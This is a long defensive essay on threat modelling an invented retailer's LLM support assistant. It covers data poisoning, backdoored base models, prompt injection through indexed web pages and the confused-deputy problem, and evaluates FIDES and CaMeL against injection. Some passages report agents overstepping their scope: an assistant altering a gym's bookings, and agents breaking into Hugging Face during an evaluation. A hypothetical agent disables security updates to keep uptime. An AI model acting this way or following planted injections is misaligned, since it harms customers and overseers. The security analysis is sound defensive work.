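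The retailer could also mix in conversations whose correct label it already knows. If one conversation in twenty is such a check, a labeller who falsifies 20 labels at random has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of avoiding every check. He is even less likely to be caught if he falsifies only labels about refunds and the checks concern delivery times. Most checks should therefore cover subjects where a wrong answer costs money.

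An attacker who can change the preparation code can do damage by removing training examples. A filter could, for instance, silently drop every conversation in which the assistant refused a refund. Inspecting the remaining examples would not reveal this, because the filter adds nothing false, but comparing the number of examples of each kind before and after preparation would.

Document indexing is also vulnerable because it fetches whatever address it receives. The owner of an approved web site could redirect the request to an address inside the retailer's network. If the indexer can reach an internal administration page, the page's text ends up in the vector index, where any customer's question might retrieve it. This is a conventional attack, and the retailer can prevent it by running the indexer where it has no route to internal systems.

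### Training and fine-tuning

For each example, a training program computes a loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker who can edit the program could add a few lines that substitute a different desired answer whenever a message contains a certain phrase. The substitution happens only in memory, so the hash of the training set on disk still matches and a reviewer who reads every example finds nothing wrong. The attacker might also get the same lines into an outside library that the program loads.

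Settings can be as dangerous as code, and teams may review them less carefully. One setting might control how much weight each data source gets. If an attacker has placed 50 poisoned examples and raises their weight twentyfold, the examples have roughly the influence of 1,000, although a model may learn less from repeated examples than from new ones.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the base model's safeguards. The supplier trained the model to refuse certain requests, but fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce those refusals. The retailer's examples consist almost entirely of helpful answers, so training on them may make the model more compliant in general. This can happen by accident, or a contributor can encourage it with examples in which the assistant grants borderline requests.

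Nagaraja and Bahsi's 2025 threat model excludes fine-tuning, so it doesn't cover this threat. Their follow-up, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), includes fine-tuning because healthcare organisations adapt their models in practice.

Before training starts, the job can verify the base model's signature, compare the training set's hash with the approved one, and reject code or settings that nobody has reviewed. These checks confirm that the inputs are the approved ones, but they can't detect a mistaken approval.

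After training, the retailer can test the fine-tuned model against the base model. Suppose the base model refuses 490 of 500 requests that it should refuse, and the fine-tuned model refuses 460. The refusal rate has fallen by 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. This test can detect a general loss of safeguards, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the 500 requests.

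The test should run as a separate process with its own credentials, because an attacker who controls the training code could otherwise make the test report a pass. In the assistant's diagram, fine-tuning writes directly to the registry (6). Putting a test in between would add a process and a flow, nine cells in total.

### Inference

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so a long answer occupies the server for longer than a short one. If the retailer's server can generate 2,000 tokens per second, it can serve 600 requests a minute with ordinary answers of 200 tokens. An attacker who asks for answers of 4,000 tokens needs only 30 requests a minute to use all of the server's capacity. A limit designed to stop floods of requests might not block so few, so the retailer should limit tokens as well.

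Nagaraja and Bahsi describe a more extreme case, in which a prompt makes the model generate text endlessly and later requests pile up in a queue. Brauchler adds that the attacker may want the computing power itself. He mentions adversarial reprogramming, in which crafted inputs make a model perform a different task for the attacker, but thinks it may be hard to do outside a laboratory. A customer can misuse the retailer's assistant in a much simpler way, by asking it to do his homework.

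Tool calls multiply the number of input tokens because the orchestrator typically sends the whole conversation again after each call. If a prompt starts at 3,000 tokens and grows by 500 each time, twenty rounds use 155,000 input tokens in total, more than fifty times the first prompt.

Servers reduce this work by keeping the intermediate results for text they have already processed and reusing them when a later prompt begins the same way. This avoids a lot of computation for the retailer, whose prompts all begin with the same instructions. But reuse also makes the response faster, which a customer can measure. If customers' messages come straight after the instructions, an attacker can guess how another customer's message begins, send that text and time the reply. A quick reply suggests that somebody else recently sent a message with the same opening. The server can remove this leak by sharing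 the cached results for the instructions but keeping everything after them separate for each customer.

A cache of finished answers is riskier. If the software files answers under the text of the question alone, the second customer to ask "Where is my parcel?" gets the first customer's delivery details. This leak requires no attacker. Filing each answer under the customer's identity as well prevents it.

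Repudiation threats at inference arise mostly from missing records. Only the orchestrator writes to the conversation log (17), so the log can record the model version reliably only if inference returns it with each completion (13). This matters most during a rollout, when the retailer is running two versions side by side. If the retailer later discovers poison in one version's training data, it will need to know which customers received that version's answers. The server should compute a hash of the weights when it loads them and attach the hash to every answer, rather than ask the model for its version, because the model may generate a plausible but incorrect number.

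### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges misuses. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives the example of an agent that installs security updates. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access to the whole file system, so it deletes the logs, which the employee could not have deleted himself.

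In the support assistant, the orchestrator is the deputy. It might connect to the customer records with a single database account that can change every row.

1. An attacker logs in under his own name and writes that he is helping his mother, whose order 4417 has the wrong address.
2. Inference produces a tool call that changes the address of order 4417 (13).
3. The orchestrator sends the change to the customer records (15), using its own account.
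4. The database accepts the change, because that account has permission.
5. The database's own records attribute the change to the orchestrator.

The analyst should record the threat as elevation of privilege at the orchestrator, because the attacker has not stolen a password or impersonated anyone to the login system, and the database has applied its rules correctly. The misleading record in the last step is a repudiation threat. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that it also delays detection, since the activity looks legitimate.

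Security engineers call the underlying mistake excessive agency, meaning the model can do more than the person using it. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* advises against checking permissions only after the model has chosen an action, because a developer may forget the check for one of the tools. The surrounding code should instead attach the customer's own session token to every call, so that a call without valid authority fails by default. It should also supply the customer's identity rather than accept it from the model. The request to change order 4417 would then fail, because the order does not belong to the attacker.

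The system also has to check permissions at every call. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, an agent that handles support tickets relies on permissions it checked only at start-up. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can then use account functions that should need fresh approval, and go on to reach the billing and refund agents.

Session tokens do not stop indirect prompt injection. If a planted passage contains an instruction to change the current user's delivery address, the orchestrator makes the change with the victim's token, which permits it because users may change their own addresses. NCC Group recommends asking the user to confirm such changes with a button that works independently of the model. But a slide in Brauchler's *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (2025) shows a user approving what looks like a friend request while the agent transfers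 money, so the retailer's confirmation page should take the new address directly from the tool call and not from the model's description of it.

### Why the same injection can be harmless or serious

David C suggests estimating the impact of a prompt injection by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the system's tools. The estimate then hardly depends on the wording of the injection. The next table shows the results of this test for the assistant with different permissions.

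| What the orchestrator may do | Worst result of an injection |
|---|---|
| Only answer questions | A customer receives false information |
| Read the logged-in customer's records | Her address leaves the system in a link |
| Change her orders | Her parcel goes to the attacker |
| Read every customer's records | One conversation exposes other people's data |
| Pay refunds | The retailer loses money, up to whatever limit the code enforces |

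Suppose that 10,000 conversations retrieve a poisoned page, the model follows its instructions in 0.5% of them, and each successful attack obtains the largest refund the code allows. The retailer loses £1,000 if the limit is £20, and £100,000 if it is £2,000. A model that was ten times as resistant would reduce either loss to a tenth. The retailer can set the refund limit itself, but it can only estimate the model's resistance by testing, and a new attack may change that resistance.

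The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out any assistant with access to customers' addresses.

### The model as a threat actor

Brauchler argues that system designers should consider the model itself a potential attacker. His 2024 argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can put text into a model's input can influence its output, and sometimes control it.
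2. Instructions to the model, or a second model that watches the first, reduce misbehaviour but do not prevent it reliably.
3. An attacker can therefore potentially use anything that the model can use.
4. So the model should have no access that the designer would deny to the attacker.

His 2025 talk turned this into a threat-modelling exercise. The analyst replaces each model that receives untrusted data with a threat actor and checks what changes. His design rule, that a model deserves only as much trust as its least trusted input, is close to the one David C cites. In their talk *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025), members of NVIDIA's AI red team, likewise warn that attackers may control the language model behind an agent and advise developers to be careful about the agent's tools.

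The exercise works well on a data-flow diagram. In the assistant, inference has only one outgoing flow, the completion (13). An attacker who controlled inference could send the orchestrator any text but could not reach the customer records directly. The analyst can then focus on whether the orchestrator would remain safe whatever arrived on that flow.

One objection is that the rule removes the functions that make the assistant useful. For example, a model that has read the manufacturer's return rules on a public web page is not allowed to change the order for the broken kettle. Brauchler conceded in 2024 that the safest design, a model that only takes in text and returns an answer, has limited uses and is unlikely to remain the norm.

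His later proposals recover some of the lost functions. One is to change the model's permissions during a conversation. The model may use the order tools while it has read only the customer's message, but the orchestrator withdraws them once a web passage enters the prompt. Another, which NCC Group describes in a later article on design patterns, is to pass on only simple data, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. In the kettle example, a separate model without tools could read the return rules and answer "retailer", "manufacturer" or "no return". Ordinary code would reject any other answer, so the main model could safely use the result.

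This blocks hidden commands but not false information. A planted page could still make the separate model answer "retailer" when the right answer is "no return", and if "retailer" automatically triggered a refund, the attack would succeed. The refund would still need a limit or a person's approval.

How strictly to apply the rule depends partly on the second premise. Brauchler claims in his 2025 slides that every guardrail "can and will be bypassed", but the measured success rates for the best current models don't support so strong a claim. The retailer might reasonably let a resistant model make £5 goodwill payments after reading a web page, but giving that model write access to every account would be much harder to justify. NCC Group says its designs have worked in real deployments, but it gives no failure rates, and it sells security tests of such systems.

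### Systems of several agents

When one agent's output becomes another's input, it must be treated as untrusted if the first agent read untrusted data. Suppose the retailer adds a refund agent that takes requests from the support assistant. An instruction hidden in a web page the assistant reads could reappear in its request, and so reach the refund agent even though that agent never reads web pages itself. NCC Group therefore gives the second model no more trust than the first. The same applies to a single assistant over time, because a poisoned summary in the conversation history can affect its next answer.

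The way agents share work can also cause problems. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a small coordination error makes agents repeatedly replan and hand tasks to one another until they exhaust the system's resources. Some then invent results, which others accept as true, and one picks a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back to the rest. An analyst who considered each agent separately might miss all of this, because every hand-over could look normal.

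NCC Group describes two arrangements that limit the spread. In an orchestration tree, a trusted model at the top assigns each task to a specialised agent but never receives that agent's output. If an attacker's text does reach the top model, the attacker can use every agent below it. In a state machine, the system moves between modes that each allow only a few functions, so it cannot buy anything while it is in a mode for reading reviews. A state machine becomes hard to maintain as functions multiply, and it can frustrate users who change their minds.

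In 2026 Brauchler still recommended specialised agents with few privileges, according to Underhill (2026) in *RSAC 2026*. He also said that an agent is an extension of its user's identity and should face the same controls as the user. This fits the threat-actor rule if an agent may do only what both its user and the least trusted author of its input may do. For example, a customer may change her own address, but the owner of a website may not change it. An assistant that has read his page on her behalf therefore may not change her address either.

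### Acting outside its scope without an attacker

A process can exceed its authority without being attacked. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses an incident, reported by ABC News on 10 August, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. Such incidents can be much larger. In July 2026, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

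STRIDE covers some of these cases because it classifies threats by the security property they violate, not by motive. To the gym, the assistant is an external entity that changed bookings without authority, so the gym's analyst can record tampering and elevation of privilege at the booking process, whether or not the assistant's user intended the changes.

The agent's owner has a harder problem, because an agent can cause harm while staying within its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that must maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. If the agent was allowed to change the update settings, it has not exceeded its privileges, and no STRIDE class quite fits. Adding a class for agents does not necessarily help. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds one called "AI Agent-Specific Attacks", but the word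 "attacks" again implies an attacker.

Replacing the model with a threat actor can fill much of this gap, since it makes the analyst consider everything the model could do, whatever the cause. Brauchler applies this to a model that shuts down a factory when it detects danger. Through malice or malfunction, the model might fail to act or might stop production constantly. He would keep the model but add fixed checks that halt the machines under known dangerous conditions.

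A customer might ask the support assistant for the earliest possible delivery. The model could cancel her order and place a new one that ships sooner, losing her a discount that has since expired. Session tokens and injection filters would not prevent this, because she is entitled to cancel and reorder, and no outsider's text is involved. An analyst who imagined a hostile model would notice that it could cancel orders. The retailer could then require the customer to confirm each cancellation and keep cancelled orders recoverable for a day.

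## External entities and trust boundaries

Most of what can mislead the support assistant's processes comes from people outside the retailer. A diagram of an ordinary web shop would show customers and perhaps a payment company, because they connect to the running service. A machine-learning system also depends on parties that may never connect to it, such as a firm that labelled its training data two years ago, and an analyst who draws only the live service will leave these parties out.

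### Outside parties that ordinary diagrams omit

| Outside party | What it supplies | How it can do harm without breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Records or text for training | It delivers poisoned data, knowingly or after an intrusion |
| Labeller | The answers that the model learns to treat as correct | He approves wrong answers |
| Author of an indexed page | Passages for the prompt | He writes a falsehood or an instruction |
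| Supplier of a base model | Weights, and often the code that loads them | It delivers a model with a backdoor |
| Provider of a hosted model | An answer to each prompt | It changes the model without notice or keeps the prompts |

The people who write a site's pages often don't own the site. If a kettle manufacturer's site has a customer forum, the retailer may approve the site because it trusts the manufacturer, and then index text written by strangers. The invented diagram has a single entity for public web sites, so the analyst should at least note beside it who can write on them.

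Published diagrams have omitted some of these parties. Jaal and Bahsi show only patients and doctors as entities. They acknowledge that the experts who label data create another attack surface, but leave the experts out to keep the case study simple. Nagaraja and Bahsi show five entities: the user, a translator, a knowledge base, a set of outside analysis models and the repository that supplies the language model. None supplies training data, because the system does no training.

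Marshall and colleagues tell teams to list data providers among their dependencies, along with software suppliers. Their example attackers include a hosted-model provider that deliberately builds a bypass into a customer's model, and a customer who finds a flaw in a common open-source component and uploads training data that exploits it. They also consider a partner who puts his own front end on someone else's face-recognition service and uses it to produce deepfakes. The partner isn't a supplier, but the service's owner still needs to include him on the diagram and have a way to revoke his access.

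The retailer's suppliers have suppliers of their own. The company behind its base model, for example, probably trained it on web pages that strangers could edit. Nobody can draw the whole chain, so it is reasonable to stop at the parties the retailer can question or replace and note what each of them relies on.

### An authenticated supplier who sends bad data

The STRIDE-per-element table lists only spoofing and repudiation as threats to an external entity. Suppose the labelling contractor delivers 5,000 conversations, and 200 of them approve refunds without proof of purchase. The contractor logged in with its own credentials, so there was no spoofing. It signed the delivery and does not deny sending it, so there was no repudiation. The connection was encrypted and the files arrived complete and on time, so there was no tampering, disclosure or denial of service on the flow (1). The analyst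 can close all five cells even though the 200 false examples are in the training set.

The table can record this threat under tampering at data preparation, where the harm happens, rather than at the entity. But analysts checking for tampering usually ask who could alter the data without permission, and the contractor had permission. They will find the threat there only if they already have dishonest suppliers in mind.

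Spoofing and repudiation, the two threat classes in the entity row, are still useful here, repudiation more so. When somebody discovers the fraud, the retailer can use the signed delivery to identify the 5,000 examples to remove before the next round of fine-tuning. Authentication therefore helps the retailer recover from the poisoning, although it did not prevent it.

An intruder could also have changed the labels on the contractor's own servers before the contractor signed them in good faith. Marshall and colleagues suggest asking whether the operators of an online data source have a way to report compromises to its users, and whether they are capable of doing so. If not, a valid signature is weak evidence that the data is sound.

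### Microsoft's guidance on boundaries

In their 2019 guidance, Marshall and colleagues call for a change in how one views trust boundaries, and they assume that data and data providers are compromised. They also include training stores, and the systems that host them, in the scope of the threat model. They called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect or mitigate it and many teams trained on unvetted public datasets. Their review questions include how the team would attack its own data sources if it wanted to harm a competitor.

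Shostack was puzzled by the heading, which he took in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020) to mean that analysts should consider where training data comes from and notice the boundaries there. He saw this as tracking all the boundaries, not viewing them differently. He thought the question "are you training from user-supplied inputs?" could become an instruction to draw a data-flow diagram that includes the training data. He also disliked the emphasis on reviews, which suggested that threat modelling happens just before release, and proposed asking early on what the team will do to onboard each new data source.

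Shostack's example shows how a diagram can clarify what access an attack requires. A companion Microsoft document described an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model finds a healthy patient abnormal, and said that this takes no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and objected that somebody could alter a copy of the image on Instagram, but they would need write access to the clinical image store to put the altered copy there.

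Shostack is right that the notation needed no change, since a trust boundary has always marked a change in the level of trust. But assuming a compromised supplier changes how far data can be trusted after it crosses the boundary. In ordinary software, data that has passed authentication and a format check is usually safe to use. Poisoned data passes both checks and remains just as dangerous in the training set.

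Microsoft's newer guidance focuses more on prompts. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* calls the code that assembles prompts a "first-class security boundary", because assumptions about trust accumulate as a system retrieves, transforms and reuses text. It recommends treating every boundary where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. In the assistant, this boundary would run through the orchestrator, well away from the edge of the diagram. A shorter Microsoft page, *Complete AI threat modeling*, recommends documenting data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions during design. It still refers readers to the 2019 guidance, so Microsoft has added to the earlier advice without withdrawing it.

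### Boundaries in the two healthcare studies

Jaal and Bahsi divide their diagram into six zones, three of them for machine learning: one for data engineering, one for model training and tuning, and one for the model registry and performance monitoring. Nagaraja and Bahsi use eight zones: users, the healthcare platform, external resources, the orchestrator, the language model, the outside model repository, model management, and logs and metrics.

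Both studies use the boundaries to decide what to analyse. They examine every flow that crosses a boundary, along with the two elements it connects. They treat an element with no connection across a boundary as trusted, and generally skip it.

The rule excluded three of Jaal and Bahsi's nine machine-learning flows from analysis. One carries the trained model from training to tuning, and they assume that organisational procedures protect it. The other two carry test queries from performance monitoring to the registry and return the predictions. An attacker who altered those predictions could make a failing model look healthy. Jaal and Bahsi do consider sabotage of the monitoring when they examine the flow that brings it validation data.

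Two of the four experts who reviewed Jaal and Bahsi's results said that insider threats were missing, and one of them mentioned rogue employees. Jaal and Bahsi replied that such threats are not specific to machine learning, but that insider threats to the machine-learning assets could be reconsidered. The skip rule is a poor fit for insiders because a dishonest data scientist already works inside the zone it treats as trusted.

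Nagaraja and Bahsi did not follow the rule strictly. Their worked example of a data store is the Data Pipeline, which they describe as serving only two processes in its own zone. Under the strict rule, they would have skipped this store and missed the threat of false metadata, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis. The metadata comes from external sources, so an outsider can reach the store through processes that the rule treats as trusted.

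### The skip rule applied to the assistant

The retailer might divide its systems into three zones according to who runs them:

- The training zone has data preparation, fine-tuning and the training set.
- The serving zone has document indexing, the orchestrator, inference, the model registry, the vector index and the conversation log.
- The customer records have a zone to themselves.

Nine of the seventeen flows then cross a boundary (1, 2, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14, 15 and 16), and the rule excludes the other eight. It also excludes the training set, the vector index and the inference process, because they exchange data only within their own zones. This reduces the analysis from 105 cells to 69.

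The skipped flows include the retrieved passages (10), the prompt (12) and the completion (13), and indirect prompt injection passes through all three. The training set and the vector index are the stores an outsider would most like to poison. The rule keeps the customer records and the flows to and from them, where conventional controls are best understood.

No known filter reliably removes every harmful instruction during document indexing, so the analyst, who still examines the web pages as they enter (8), may miss an injection there. The retailer therefore also needs controls further in, such as limits on what a tool call may do, but the rule removes the flow that carries the tool call. Some threats arise wholly inside the serving zone and have no entry point to examine, such as a search that ignores an internal document's permissions or a cache at inference that gives one customer another's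 text.

The rule assumes that trust depends on location. This is often reasonable for code, since the retailer has little reason to expect an attack on the orchestrator from its own index server. But a stranger's web page does not become more trustworthy when the retailer stores a copy of it.

Another possible reply is that the zones are too large. Jaal and Bahsi put a boundary between data engineering and training because different teams may handle the labelled data and attackers may be especially interested in it. Nagaraja and Bahsi gave the language model its own zone. The next table shows what happens if the retailer adds such boundaries to the invented assistant one at a time.

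| Boundaries | Flows that cross | Stores and processes skipped | Cells left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One around everything the retailer runs | 5 | Inference and all five stores | 47 |
| The three zones | 9 | Training set, vector index, inference | 69 |
| And one around the vector index | 11 | Training set, inference | 78 |
| And one around inference | 14 | Training set | 93 |
| And one around the training set | 16 | None | 102 |

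With all the boundaries in place, the rule skips only the flow from the orchestrator to the log (17). That removes three cells out of 105, so the retailer might as well drop the rule. The extra boundaries also have to go in the right places, and an analyst who knows that the vector index needs one has already found the threat.

The retailer could avoid this circularity by following a general rule to draw a boundary around every store that holds outsiders' content and every model that reads that content. This would work, but the boundaries would then depend mainly on where the content came from rather than on the zones.

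### Marking data by origin

NCC Group treats a model's output as untrusted if the model has read untrusted text, so trust depends on where the data came from rather than where it sits in the system. NCC Group also recommends replacing such output with a placeholder in later prompts to any model that can take actions. Analysts can apply the same principle to a diagram by noting beside each flow who can influence its content.

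Software can enforce the principle with information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which each piece of data carries a label. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes recent applications of the technique to language-model agents, including FIDES, from Microsoft, and CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES. Its integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from both kinds of data is untrusted:

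T ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ combines two labels. A confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data, and combining two keeps only the people in both sets. If order staff and the customer may read an order, and order staff and fraud investigators may read the fraud rules, then only order staff may read a summary of both.

Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. Another allows the agent to send data only to people permitted to read it.

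Labels alone would soon paralyse an agent, because a single web passage in the conversation makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES therefore hides such data from the planner, the model that chooses the actions. With FIDES, the assistant could handle the broken kettle like this:

1. The customer asks for a return if the manufacturer's rules allow one.
2. The search finds a passage with the rules. Its label is U, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
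3. The planner has a separate model, which has no tools, read the variable and answer yes or no.
4. The answer is also untrusted, but its label records that it can only be yes or no. A policy may accept it, because one bit is too small to carry an instruction.
5. The planner requests the return, and the code checks the labels before carrying it out.

The planner may also read a variable in full, but it can then no longer take consequential actions. CaMeL is stricter because its planner writes the entire plan as a short program before any outside data arrives. A web page can influence which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step.

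### Measured security and loss of function

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The attacks were injections that named the tools the agent should misuse. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with the checks on.

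Costa and colleagues reached that zero by reclassifying three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring had counted as successes against FIDES with the checks on. They inspected the cases by hand, and their grounds for reclassifying attacks included that a policy permitted the action or that the attack changed only the wording of a text. For the retailer, a changed text could be a false guarantee that a customer relies on.

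The cost in completed tasks was considerable, even with no attack under way.

| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four environments fell from 84% to 50% with FIDES. Hiding data recovered some of the completion lost to the checks in every environment except travel, where most tools were safe to use after the agent had read untrusted text and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised travel completion to 68%. Other failures are intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

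*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of CaMeL with newer models in multi-agent systems. Over 949 attacked tasks on each of five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

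Those two models had the least security to gain. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, compared with 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt to a model have broken every frontier model in large tests. Still, a retailer with a strong model would certainly lose some function in exchange for protection against attacks that this benchmark mostly does not contain.

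The remaining 0.2% came from lost labels. One agent correctly treated outside text as data but included it in a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The same failure could occur in any design that passes text on without its label. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. No attack then succeeded, but task completion fell by another 3.2 points on average.

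In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual comparison exaggerates the loss. Agents without labels often ask a person to approve each consequential action, and benchmark scores don't penalise these requests. When they counted only tasks that OpenAI's o3-mini completed without approval, a basic agent completed 24.3% and FIDES 50.1%. Their own version, Prudentia, completed 59.1% by telling the planner which labels and policies apply, so that it can avoid plans the code would block.

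Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text, which changes the text's label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement covers everything in the email, including any line the user overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their tests that people stop harmful actions, and they leave the design of the approval screens to later work.

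There is disagreement about how well FIDES follows influence through an agent. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that, across 400 scenarios, FIDES had an F1 score of 0.52 at detecting that data from some source had affected a later action, compared with 0.93 for the paper's own tool, NeuroTaint. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The benchmark also came from the paper, and includes many cases where a text influences a decision without being copied. Costa and colleagues do not claim full protection in such cases, since their guarantee excludes information that leaks through the agent's choice of actions. NeuroTaint examines records afterwards and does not block anything.

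All these results depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked every data field that AgentDojo's attacks use as untrusted, so no attack could arrive under a trusted label. The retailer has no list of the fields attackers will use and would have to decide, for example, whether to trust the manufacturer's own pages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a signature from a known maintainer might justify looser restrictions on a document. This would restore useful functions, but bad data from an authenticated supplier would then carry the trusted label.

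FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia also trust the planner's model. If the base model came with a backdoor and the customer's own message contained the trigger, the planner could choose a harmful action without reading anything untrusted. The policy on consequential actions would allow the action, because labels on prompts do not record where the weights came from.

### Passing the risk to a supplier

Nagaraja and Bahsi exclude poisoned training data from their analysis because they expect the supplier of their language model to secure its training under a service-level agreement. They list this as a limitation and concede that such poisoning could make the model's output unreliable.

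A contract can oblige the supplier to screen its data, report intrusions, replace a faulty model and pay compensation. It also spares the retailer from analysing a training system it could not inspect anyway. But the model still runs on the retailer's servers and requests actions with the retailer's permissions. If a hidden trigger makes it approve refunds, the retailer loses the money and can claim it back only if it can prove that the supplier's model was at fault. With a freely downloadable model, which Nagaraja and Bahsi also allow for, the retailer may have nobody to claim from, because open licences usually disclaim liability.

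The retailer should therefore record the threat at the first element it controls. In the assistant this is fine-tuning, where the base model arrives (5). There the retailer would note that the model may contain a backdoor, whatever the supplier promises in the contract, and list the measures it can still take: testing the model's behaviour, limiting refunds, and keeping an older model from a different supplier as a fallback.

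Hosted models leave different gaps. Jaal and Bahsi mention provider administrators who can be only partly trusted, weak separation between the provider's customers, and outages caused by shared hardware. Nagaraja and Bahsi add a stolen API key and a server that poses as the provider's. An agreement may promise 99.9% availability, which permits almost nine hours of outage a year, and the retailer has to decide what its customers will see during those hours.

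## How analysts decide which threat classes apply

An analyst can apply the STRIDE-per-element table correctly and still miss an ML-specific threat, such as false examples from the labelling contractor in the hypothetical support assistant.

To deal with this problem, some analysts keep the six threat classes and reword the questions. Others start with the properties a model should have, add a category, work from a catalogue of known attacks, or put machine-learning assets into the diagram.

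### Rewording the six questions

The simplest method uses the table of threat classes unchanged. The analyst identifies an element's type and looks up its threat classes. For each class, the analyst asks the usual question and a second one about people who break no access rule.

| Class | Usual question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| S | Can somebody pose as another person or program? | Can a text pass as the work of someone the system trusts? |
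| T | Can somebody change data or code without permission? | Can somebody who may supply data use it to change what the model does? |
| R | Can somebody deny an action? | Can the owner show which data, passage or model version led to an output? |
| I | Can somebody read data without permission? | Do the answers reveal training data, instructions or weights? |
| D | Can somebody stop the service? | Can an input make the answers useless or very slow while the server keeps running? |
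| E | Can somebody gain powers he does not have? | Can the author of a text get the system to do what he may not do himself? |

For the flow from the labelling contractor (1), the second tampering question leads straight to the false labels.

Marshall and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting with known attacks on machine learning and giving each a "traditional parallel". Targeted poisoning resembles a trojan-infected computer where the attacker remains after the first break-in. Indiscriminate poisoning resembles denial of service by an authenticated user, and model inversion resembles covert information disclosure. These comparisons help security engineers and data scientists talk to each other, which was one purpose of the guidance.

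The weakness of rewording is that it covers only attacks people already know about. The disclosure question above mentions weights only because researchers had already extracted models through queries.

### Starting from properties and failure modes

Mauri and Damiani (2021), in *STRIDE-AI*, begin with the assets, such as labelled data, validation data and the model's outputs. The analyst asks how each asset could fail to do its job and which security property the failure would violate. The threat class follows from the property. They define the six properties for machine learning roughly as follows:

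- **Authenticity** (violated by spoofing): people can verify that the model produced the output.
- **Integrity** (tampering): unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information that the model uses or generates.
- **Non-repudiation** (repudiation): nobody can deny that the model produced the output.
- **Confidentiality** (information disclosure): using the model exposes nothing except its input and output.
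- **Availability** (denial of service): the model computes useful outputs that are clearly different from random noise.
- **Authorisation** (elevation of privilege): only authorised parties can give the model inputs and receive its outputs.

Mauri and Damiani make confidentiality more precise. Let f be the training set and F the model trained on it. Replace one entry e with a random entry r, and train a second model, F′, on the result:

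f′ = f − {e} + {r}

The training set is confidential if somebody who observes F learns no more about e than somebody who observes F′. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails this test because it answers each query with the label of the most similar training example, so it must contain the whole training set. Membership inference also violates confidentiality because it reveals whether e was in the training set.

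A later version of the method, from 2022, uses failure mode and effects analysis, which Jaal and Bahsi trace to safety engineering. An engineer lists what a component is supposed to do, how it could fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. For example, the retailer's training set is supposed to contain correct answers. One failure mode is that some examples approve refunds without proof of purchase, and the effect is that the assistant learns to do the same. The cause could be a dishonest labeller, an intruder, or an honest labeller who misunderstood the refund policy. An analyst using STRIDE would probably miss the honest mistake, because it involves no attacker.

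Mauri and Damiani applied their 2021 method to a renewable-energy company that uses a model to predict equipment failures. Sensors send readings to a logger card, which signs them. The company adds labels and streams the training data to an outside platform. Labelled data needs authenticity and integrity, so the analyst considers spoofing and tampering. An attacker could tamper with the stream by adding false readings or changing the labels. The signatures rule out false readings but do not protect the labels, because the company adds them after the card has signed the readings.

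Mapping failures to threat classes is less systematic than it appears. Mauri and Damiani's general table omits tampering from the threats to raw data, even though it lists an attack in which someone secretly modifies raw data. The energy case study does list tampering for all three of its raw-data assets. The general table also omits information disclosure from the threats to a model's outputs, even though it gives eavesdropping as the known attack on them. An analyst who copied the general table would miss the threat class that each of these attacks most obviously suggests.

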